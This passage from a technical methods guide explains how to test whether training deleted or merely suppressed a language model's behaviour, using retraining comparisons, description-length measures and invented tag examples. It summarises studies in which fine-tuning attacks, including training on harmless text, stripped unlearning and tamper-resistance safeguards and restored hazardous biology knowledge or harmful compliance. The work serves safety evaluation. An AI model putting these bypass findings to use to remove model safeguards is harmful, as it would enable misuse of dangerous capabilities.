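recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

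For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the information had survived unlearning. Stronger unlearning made little difference. In one series with RMU, accuracy on the dates remained high after retraining even when unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material to 25%.

Unlike the recovered fraction R, the recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the model would have recovered (70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 83%, of the original's lead over chance. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but it matters much more at low recovery rates.

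Most of the invented birthdays were still recoverable after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after training on wrong answers or with gradient difference. Since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods must also have scored below 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it reached 31.2% at best. The two methods had apparently removed most of what fine-tuning had taught, or hidden it in a way that this test could not undo.

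The control's 31.2% is slightly above the 25% expected by chance. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes and kept the best result on the held-out questions. Choosing the best of so many scores raises the result a little, so 31.2% is a fairer baseline than 25%.

These birthdays are a better comparison for the BRIEF tag than the historical dates, because the developer also taught the tag's meaning by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, later training may delete a recently taught condition more easily than you would expect from the 88% figure. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

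To check that retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, researchers built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to forget some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy was then 35% on the birthdays it was trained to forget and 82% on the others. The layers that had learned the birthdays had not changed, so the knowledge was still there. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

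The test can still miss surviving information. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some facts would not uncover the others. The facts must also be independent, which is difficult to arrange. Deeb and Roger cut a set of 3,260 questions about hazardous knowledge to 785, though most of the questions they discarded could probably have been kept safely. Duplicate names in their birthday data also changed a conclusion. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after two of the unlearning methods disappeared.

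A rule like "answer briefly after BRIEF" is harder to test with held-out examples than a list of facts. Any example of the rule teaches all of it, so examples about history can teach a model to give brief answers about cookery. Success on held-out subjects therefore shows that the model generalises, but not that it remembered the rule.

A developer who plans ahead can create independent cases by inventing 40 tags and randomly assigning one of four effects, such as a brief answer or a formal tone, to each. After later training has stopped all the tags from working, the developer retrains the model on 32 of them and tests the other eight. A model that never learned the tags can only guess, so it will be right about 25% of the time.

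When the behaviour depends on a single tag, the developer needs to test for an arbitrary detail of the original behaviour that the retraining examples leave out. Suppose the original model answered tagged questions briefly, but answered tagged recipe requests with only a list of ingredients. The developer retrains on tagged history and science questions, then sends tagged recipe requests. If the ingredient lists return in the model under test but not in the comparison model, the model cannot have learned them from the retraining examples.

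Lost behaviour can sometimes be restored without any examples of it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained language model answered 87% of 422 factual questions correctly, but fine-tuning on new facts made its accuracy on the old ones collapse. Removing a single internal direction kept accuracy on the old facts close to its earlier level, while removing a random direction made no difference. Removing a direction adds no answers to a network, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

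The edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts, which could mean that it only undid some of the training. To check this, the study compared the edited model with earlier stages of training that had the same accuracy on the new facts. When both answered 34% of the new facts correctly, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%. No stage of training had produced this combination of old and new knowledge. If a similar edit brought back D for the BRIEF tag without any training on tagged prompts, that would be strong evidence of suppression, but a failed edit would not show that the pathway was gone.

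### Measuring information in bits

Counting training examples ignores how much each one teaches, which can range from nothing new to a whole rule. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues propose measuring how much usable information a model gains from its training examples. A model should gain less when fine-tuning restores a suppressed behaviour than when it teaches a new one.

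The measure builds on prequential coding, a way of sending data using a model that learns from each item sent. Suppose Alice has a list of prompts with their correct labels, "brief" or "long", and Bob has only the prompts. They start with identical copies of a model. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, with shorter codes for likelier labels. Both then train their copies on that example in the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next label.

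Encoding a label to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 4.3 bits for 0.05. This length is also the model's loss on the example, which ordinary training tries to reduce, so anyone with a training log can calculate the total length.

Part of the total reflects uncertainty that the model never overcomes. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

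EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum includes only the loss from the first time the model sees each example, so later passes through the data affect EDL only by changing L_test.

In the invented run below, both models start out giving "brief" and "long" about equal probability. One then recovers the tag's meaning quickly, while the other learns it slowly.

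| Example | Loss of recovering model (bits) | Loss of slow learner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 4.80 |
| Final test loss | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For the recovering model,

EDL = 1.65 − 5 × 0.10 = 1.15 bits,

and for the slow learner,

EDL = 4.80 − 5 × 0.90 = 0.30 bits.

The slow learner has the lower EDL because it has hardly learned anything yet. A low EDL indicates recovery only if the behaviour has also returned, so the two models should be compared at the same final performance. If the slow learner's loss keeps falling by 0.02 bits per example, it reaches 0.10 after 45 examples. Its losses then total 25.2 bits, so its EDL is 25.2 − 45 × 0.10 = 20.7 bits. It has absorbed 18 times as much information as the recovering model to reach the same result.

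A single run on five examples doesn't give a reliable estimate, because one surprising label can dominate the sum. Repeating the run with different examples in different orders reduces this problem. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so runs are comparable only if these match.

### What counts as information

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what the measure includes and excludes. In the first, the labels are random. No model can predict new random binary labels with an average loss below 1 bit, so five examples give an EDL of about 5 − 5 × 1 = 0. Memorising the five labels doesn't help a model predict new ones, and if it makes the model overconfident, test loss rises and EDL can become negative.

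Retraining with shuffled BRIEF tags provides a similar control, but its EDL will not be exactly zero because the model under test starts out strongly favouring long answers. If it gives brief answers a probability of 5% with or without the tag, its loss is 4.32 bits on a brief answer and 0.07 bits on a long one, or 2.20 bits on average when half the answers are brief. Once it learns that half are brief, its average loss drops to 1 bit. It has absorbed usable information, but D is still zero because it has learned nothing about the tag. Subtracting the EDL of the shuffled-tag run roughly corrects for this.

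Learning a format can be misleading in a similar way. If every correct answer begins with "The answer is", a model soon learns to predict those words, and its loss falls quickly even if it gets no more answers right. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that give the answer, or normalising the outputs first. For the BRIEF tag, the developer could score only the choice between "brief" and "long" instead of every word in the response. Otherwise EDL would mostly measure how well the model predicts the wording of the sample answers.

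A single example can also provide many bits of information. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally plausible, and only one of them requires a brief answer to the first prompt. The model gives "brief" a probability of 1/8, so if the correct label is "brief", its loss is 3 bits. That label also rules out the other seven rules. If the model then predicts every new label perfectly, its EDL is 3 − 1 × 0 = 3 bits.

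Donoway and colleagues state that one example can add no more to EDL than log₂ k bits, where k is the number of possible labels, which would be 1 bit for two labels. This limit holds for the average label, but an unlikely label can exceed it, as it does here. Their broader point still holds that one good example may be enough to select the right rule if the model already has it among a small number of candidates.

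This strengthens the objection to reverse fine-tuning. A comparison model that has never seen the tag may already assign some probability to the rule "the first word sets the length of the answer". One training pair could then be enough to make it follow the rule, even though it has no old pathway to restore.

EDL also depends on how often the condition occurs. If only one prompt in a hundred has the tag, and learning what the tag means saves 1 bit on those prompts, the average test loss falls by 0.01 bits, so EDL would barely register even a complete return of the behaviour. Putting the tag on half the test prompts avoids this.

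### Curves for elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation, where fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, where the model has to acquire it. They expect EDL per example to change differently in the two cases as the training set grows. The invented models above illustrate the difference.

| Number of examples | EDL per example, recovering model | EDL per example, slow learner |
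|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 5 | 0.23 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 45 | 0.03 bits | 0.46 bits |

The recovering model gets most of what it needs from the first few examples and little from the rest, so its curve falls from the start. The slow learner's curve rises because each new example makes the earlier ones more useful. This can happen, for instance, when a task has several parts and the model has to learn most of them before it can do well.

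The curve for newly taught behaviour also falls eventually. In a simplified model where each example illustrates one of K concepts chosen at random, EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples, or about 45 examples for 25 concepts. A developer whose smallest training set had 100 examples would then see a falling curve whether the behaviour was restored or newly taught, so the series of training sets has to start with one or two examples.

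Donoway and colleagues report that experiments confirmed the difference. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that included arithmetic and reasoning. EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an ability the model already had, and rose at first when training taught a new one. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to almost zero.

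Their most convincing experiment changed whether a model had the relevant skill. They first taught models multiplication in ordinary operator notation, then measured EDL on a task that required it. The task had produced a teaching curve before, but after this preparation the curve looked like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Since the researchers had supplied the skill, its presence must have caused the change. A suppressed pathway may behave differently, because the model also has to undo the later training against it.

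The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

The number of weights that need to change may also help distinguish restored behaviour from newly taught behaviour. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, far fewer than LoRA normally uses, and closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. So few parameters as 10 to 100 cannot store much new knowledge, so most of the improvement they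 produced presumably came from abilities the models already had. A developer could apply the same restriction to both the model under test and the comparison model and see which regains more of D. The paper describes this only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

### Conditions stated in ordinary words

None of these methods fully answers the objection for a tag like BRIEF, because pretrained models already understand the word and have plenty of practice with the behaviour. *Research note on window shifting training*, which uses prompt prefixes to change the length of a model's answers, chose length as its main test case partly because models have so much experience writing answers of different lengths.

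Suppose the model under test needs one pair to reach the target and the comparison model needs two. The ratio is 2, but a difference of one pair could easily be chance. Both models would also have a low EDL and a curve that falls from the start, because fine-tuning would elicit an existing ability in both. In the model under test, that ability may come from the pathway the developer trained or from the general understanding of "brief" that both models acquired in pretraining, and EDL cannot distinguish between these sources. A behaviour can therefore return by elicitation even if the pathway that once produced it is gone.

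The comparison model's training can also distort the result in the other direction. Because it saw BRIEF with both long and short answers, it may have learned to disregard the word's ordinary meaning. It would then learn the tag more slowly, which would inflate the ratio. A second comparison model that never saw the tag would help detect this. If the model under test learns much faster than the first comparison model but no faster than the second, its lead is probably due to the first having learned to disregard the word's meaning.

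Using a meaningless tag such as VELK in a planned experiment would remove most of the difficulty, because a model that had never learned the tag would have no reason to connect it with length. For an existing model that uses BRIEF, the best evidence of restored behaviour would be the return of an arbitrary detail that the word does not suggest, such as the ingredient lists. If the original behaviour had no such detail, these methods may be unable to distinguish an old pathway from a new one.

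The original training may also never have built much of a pathway, and may only have strengthened a link between the word "brief" and short answers that pretraining had already created. The comparison model would then share nearly all of the same internal steps, and the part that later training could have deleted might be too small to detect from a difference in learning speed.

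## Reading the results together, including when nothing returns

Each test can fail in ways the other does not, so the two results are more informative together. In this table, a test "recovers" the behaviour only if the model under test beats the comparison model by the margin the tester set in advance.

| Last-layer test | Brief fine-tuning | Best-supported reading | Rival reading | Next check |
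|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | Suppressed near the output | The comparison model learns unusually slowly, which exaggerates the lead | Add a second comparison model; test an arbitrary detail that the examples left out |
| Does not recover | Recovers | Suppressed earlier, so that the information no longer reaches the last hidden state | Fine-tuning built a new route from surviving parts | Fit a classifier at every layer, before and after fine-tuning |
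| Recovers | Does not recover | The information survives, but the fine-tuning run failed to use it | The hidden state still carries the tag, but its link to the behaviour is gone | Change the learning rate and the examples; attach the original final layer |
| Does not recover | Does not recover | No surviving pathway found, so deletion is possible | Unsuitable settings, poor examples or trained resistance | Run the same procedure on a model known to have kept part of its pathway |

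The apparent contradiction in the third row more likely comes from the fine-tuning run than from the model. Fine-tuning the whole model also adjusts the final layer, so it could in principle make the same repair as retraining that layer alone. But a tester may fit the new layer on hundreds of examples until it stops improving, and then fine-tune on only eight.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) showed that the same training objective can produce the results in either the first or the last row. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress 16 features into four numbers. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the other 15. They measured recovery as the probability that the B output is higher for an input containing B than for one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

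With the compressing layer frozen, this training lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.504, and resetting a single constant in B's output raised it back to 0.820. When the compressing layer could change as fast as the rest of the network, the same repair gave only 0.501, and a linear classifier's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Networks with an extra trainable layer gave an intermediate result. Resetting the constant and B's output weights brought their score to 0.688, compared with 0.787 before the suppression.

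Samanta and colleagues also trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, and found that this could weaken B's contribution too. Rewarding long answers might similarly weaken a tag's pathway just by improving something else that uses the same part of the hidden state. More flexible classifiers still detected some information about B, so a failed linear test doesn't prove that the information is gone.

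### Why a failed recovery is weak evidence of deletion

One training setting that restores the behaviour is enough to show that it can return. If a setting doesn't restore it, that is good evidence of deletion only if other reasonable settings don't restore it either.

Much of the evidence on this comes from research into durable safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Researchers test these safeguards by trying to fine-tune them away, much as in reverse fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the study's own rigorous tests. To remove hazardous biology knowledge, TAR pushes the model's hidden states for such material towards random directions, then trains the model to resist later fine-tuning.

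Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the models that TAR's developers had released. They made small changes to the original tests and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing gets 25% right.

| Change to the test | Earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with the examples in different orders | Near 25% in two settings, about 45% in a third | Above 60% in the best run of every setting |
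| Standard training software instead of the study's own | Recovery varied widely between runs | Recovery was generally larger and steadier |
| Learning rate rises more slowly at first and declines later | Recovery sometimes failed | Recovery was consistent |
| Low-rank update (LoRA) instead of all weights | Partial recovery | Large recovery, as the original study had also found |
| Different prompt template, with free-text answers and no retraining | Near 25% | Above 45% |

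An accuracy above 60% is close to what the model scored before it received the safeguard. The last row is about an earlier version of the protected model. A later version did not have that weakness, but it reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues traced some of the failed recoveries to the first few training steps. Very large gradients made the model's error rise sharply, probably because the oversized updates damaged the model. The slower start prevented this and the knowledge came back, so those failures were evidence only of an unstable run. A tester can check the training log for the same problem before drawing any conclusion about the pathway.

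The restricted LoRA update recovered more here than updating all the weights did, so the tester should try both before concluding that a pathway is gone.

The variation between runs also affects how many failures a tester needs. Suppose a procedure restores a surviving behaviour in 30% of runs. The probability that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so five failures are weak evidence of deletion. The tester needs nine runs to bring that probability below 0.05. The comparison model needs the same number of runs, because the best of nine results will usually be higher than a typical one.

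Averages can hide the setting that recovers the behaviour. TAR's developers tested it against 28 variations of fine-tuning and reported the mean result in their main table. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 used the same approach and data with different settings. A mean is useful for comparing two models under identical conditions, but judging whether any of the behaviour survived depends on the best recovery, provided the comparison model does not match it.

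### Examples, stopping points and trained resistance

The choice of retraining examples can also produce a false negative. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts from TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on examples about the same topic as the lost facts restored nothing, even over many steps, while retraining on examples with a similar sentence structure restored the lost keywords after a few. When the behaviour depends on a tag, the retraining prompts should therefore keep the original layout, with the tag in the same position and the same kind of question after it.

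A run can also end too early. If D is still rising when training stops, a low final value shows little. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about concepts they had unlearned and recorded accuracy after each pass through the text. Accuracy had levelled off by the second pass, so stopping there was reasonable.

Sometimes a behaviour returns after training on unrelated data, which is strong evidence that it was suppressed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that it was never meant to forget, and it regained much of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. They also tested Representation Noising, a similar safeguard meant to remove a model's ability to answer harmful questions. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored that ability.

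In small networks that learned logical clauses, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated fine-tuning mostly moved the weights back along the path they had taken during erasure. In the edited models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the old behaviour returned even though the weights took a different path. A reversal of the earlier weight change is therefore evidence of suppression, but the lack of a reversal isn't evidence against it.

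This suggests an easy first step for any tag. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions and answers without the tag, then measures D. If D rises, the examples cannot have taught the model the tag's meaning. If D doesn't rise, the result is inconclusive, and the developer goes on to the paired examples.

A model may also have been trained to resist later fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such resistance in 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of attack, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They searched through 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance and usefulness. In every model, at least one attack brought this score above 0.74 without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

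Resistance to fine-tuning can nevertheless make a surviving ability look deleted in a brief test. In a weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, the Booster safeguard reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That attack lasted at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82.

The limit on lost general knowledge also matters when the behaviour doesn't return. Without that limit, the settings that produced the highest harmfulness score cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. Retraining that does this much damage can also stop an intact pathway from working, so a failure to recover the behaviour is weak evidence of deletion unless the model keeps its other abilities.

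If the tester suspects resistance, they can train both models on a new, unrelated tag with the same number of pairs. If the model under test is much slower to learn this tag too, something is slowing its learning in general, because resistance specific to the old tag would not affect the new one.

### What real absence looks like

Researchers can be sure that knowledge is absent if the model never had a chance to learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) came close to meeting this condition by filtering text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They designed this filter to remove too much rather than too little, but some relevant text probably remained.

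O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had removed from their training data. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers report that a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo existing safeguards added after pretraining.

Their comparison with circuit breaking is more useful for judging suppression. Circuit breaking takes a model that has already learned unwanted material and scrambles the hidden states that the material produces. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken and filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their accuracy on dangerous biology, while the filtered models' accuracy did not change. Since the filtered models learned nothing relevant from the Wikipedia text, the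 circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge already.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models scored lower only because they had too little practice at multiple-choice questions. They gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on nearly 99,000 documents in that format. Accuracy on the biology questions that were hardest to guess rose from 33.9% to 35.8% in the filtered model and from 43.6% to 45.6% in the unfiltered one. The gap stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it. Even the filtered model scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so a score above chance does not by itself show that knowledge survived.

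The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. A developer can run a similar test by stating the tag's meaning in the prompt. If the model then answers briefly, it can still follow a request for brevity, and the problem is in the link between the tag and that request.

Filtering training data was much less effective against general tendencies than against precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. These models resisted fine-tuning towards harmful answers only slightly better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from many other sources.

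The link between a tag and short answers is arbitrary, but the style itself is familiar. A model that had never learned the tag would need to learn only that one association, perhaps from a few hundred examples. It would therefore learn the tag about as fast as the comparison model, rather than failing for thousands of steps as happened with biology.

### An invented example: the tag K7

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a language model to answer in under 40 words when the prompt begins with K7, an arbitrary tag, and later rewards long answers until the tag stops working. In the comparison model's training, K7 carried no information about answer length.

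Before retraining, the developer decides to use eight pairs of examples, 30 training steps and five runs per model. A lead of at least 0.3 in the recovered fraction will count as evidence of suppression. The developer measures D on 400 other questions, each with and without the tag.

| Model | Brief answers with K7 | Brief answers without K7 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 4% | 0.90 |
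| Model under test, before retraining | 4% | 3% | 0.01 |
| Model under test, after eight pairs | 87% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Comparison model, before retraining | 4% | 3% | 0.01 |
| Comparison model, after eight pairs | 19% | 4% | 0.15 |
| Comparison model, after 160 pairs | 86% | 4% | 0.82 |

The recovered fraction for the model under test is

R = (0.82 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.81 / 0.89 ≈ 0.91.

On the same scale, the comparison model scores (0.15 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 0.16, which is 0.75 below the model under test. It also needs 20 times as many pairs to reach the same D. Across the five runs, D ranges from 0.77 to 0.86 in the model under test and from 0.08 to 0.23 in the comparison model, so chance differences between runs can't explain the gap.

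When the developer replaces K7 with M3, another arbitrary tag, the retrained model answers only 6% of the prompts briefly, so it has not just learned to shorten its answers after any code at the start of a prompt.

For the last-layer test, the developer uses copies of both models from before they were fine-tuned on the eight pairs. A classifier trained on K7 pairs could just detect the tag's characters, so the developer trains the classifier on ordinary requests for short or long answers and then applies it to the K7 pairs. It is 88% accurate on the model under test and 53% on the comparison model. The last hidden state of the model under test still represents K7 much as it represents a request for brevity.

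The two results belong in the first row of the four-way table, so the verdict is that the rewards for long answers mostly suppressed the K7 pathway, and that much of it still works as far as the last hidden state. The recovered fraction of 0.91 measures behaviour and does not mean that 91% of the pathway survived, because fine-tuning on the eight pairs may have repaired some steps and replaced others. The factor of 20 would also change with a different comparison model, so it is not a precise measure of how much remained.

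### How the verdict changes

**The tag is BRIEF.** Suppose the model under test gives the same results, but the comparison model reaches a D of 0.80 with eight pairs. Its recovered fraction is then 0.79 / 0.89 = 0.89, and the lead shrinks to 0.02. The verdict is inconclusive, because the word's ordinary meaning is enough to explain the quick return. Testing for an arbitrary detail that the eight pairs leave out might still settle the matter.

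**The model becomes brief everywhere.** Suppose the retrained model answers briefly on 97% of prompts with K7 and 95% of those without it. D is then 0.02 and R is about 0.01. Samanta and colleagues produced a similar false recovery in their autoencoder by replacing B's score with its absolute value. This increased B's output, but the recovery score was 0.159, far below chance, because inputs without B now usually got higher outputs than inputs with it.

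The last-layer result was measured before training on the eight pairs and has not changed, so the third row of the table now applies. The model still represents K7 as a request for brevity, but this run did not restore K7's control over length. The developer should check that the untagged half of each pair was in the training data, then repeat the run with a lower learning rate.

**Nothing returns.** Suppose D is still 0.02 after eight pairs, brief answers remain rare with or without the tag, and the classifier trained on ordinary requests is only 52% accurate on the K7 pairs. The developer should check probabilities as well as finished answers before considering deletion. In another version of their autoencoder, Samanta and colleagues reduced B's typical output to about a twentieth of its original size, but the recovery score only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. Similarly, K7 might still make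 the model slightly more likely to stop early without ever producing an answer under 40 words.

Next, the developer needs a model on which the procedure should succeed. They can make one by freezing the first half of the original model's layers and training the rest to ignore K7, as Deeb and Roger did with their birthdays dataset. If eight pairs don't restore K7 in this model either, the procedure is probably too weak to support any conclusion.

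If they do restore it, the developer returns to the model under test and tries all 12 combinations of three learning rates, two update methods and two ways of starting the run. Suppose the best D from eight pairs is 0.17 in the model under test and 0.18 in the comparison model, and both need about 160 pairs to reach 0.82. The model under test then behaves like a model that never learned the tag. This is the best evidence for deletion that the two tests can give, and the developer can reasonably call the result consistent with deletion.

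If the model under test needs 400 pairs instead, the case for deletion is weaker, because something other than deletion must be slowing it down. The cause may be general damage, trained resistance or a strong learned preference for long answers after K7, like the one that slowed relearning in Luo and colleagues' models.

### A short form for reporting a result

The report should give enough detail for another researcher to repeat the test. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* gives the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes and the kind of text used, and notes that this text leaves out direct answers to the test questions. The framework *TamperTest* measures behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after it, which would show whether the model under test was ahead early before the comparison model caught up. The whole report for K7 could fit in one table.

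| Item | Result for K7 |
|---|---|
| Condition and behaviour | K7 at the start of the prompt; answers under 40 words |
| Conditional effect D | Original 0.90; before the test 0.01; after eight pairs 0.82 |
| Comparison model | Same base and later training, with K7 unrelated to length; D of 0.15 after eight pairs |
| Recovered fraction | 0.91, compared with 0.16 in the comparison model |
| Pairs needed for a D of 0.82 | 8, compared with 160 |
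| Last-layer test | 88% accuracy, compared with 53%; classifier trained on ordinary requests |
| Training | All weights; learning rate 0.00001; batches of 16 examples; 30 steps; D measured after 0, 10 and 30 steps |
| Variation | Five runs per model; D from 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 |
| Side effects | Brief answers without K7 rose from 3% to 5%; general knowledge score fell from 61% to 60% |
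| Verdict | Mostly suppressed, with usable information still reaching the last hidden state |
| Not tested | A second comparison model; whether the original steps are running again |

A report of a negative result needs the same items, plus every setting the developer tried and the result on the model with frozen layers. The verdict might read: "K7 did not return after eight pairs in any of 12 settings, although the same procedure restored it in a model with its early layers intact. With more pairs, the model learned K7 at the same pace as the comparison model. This is consistent with deletion."
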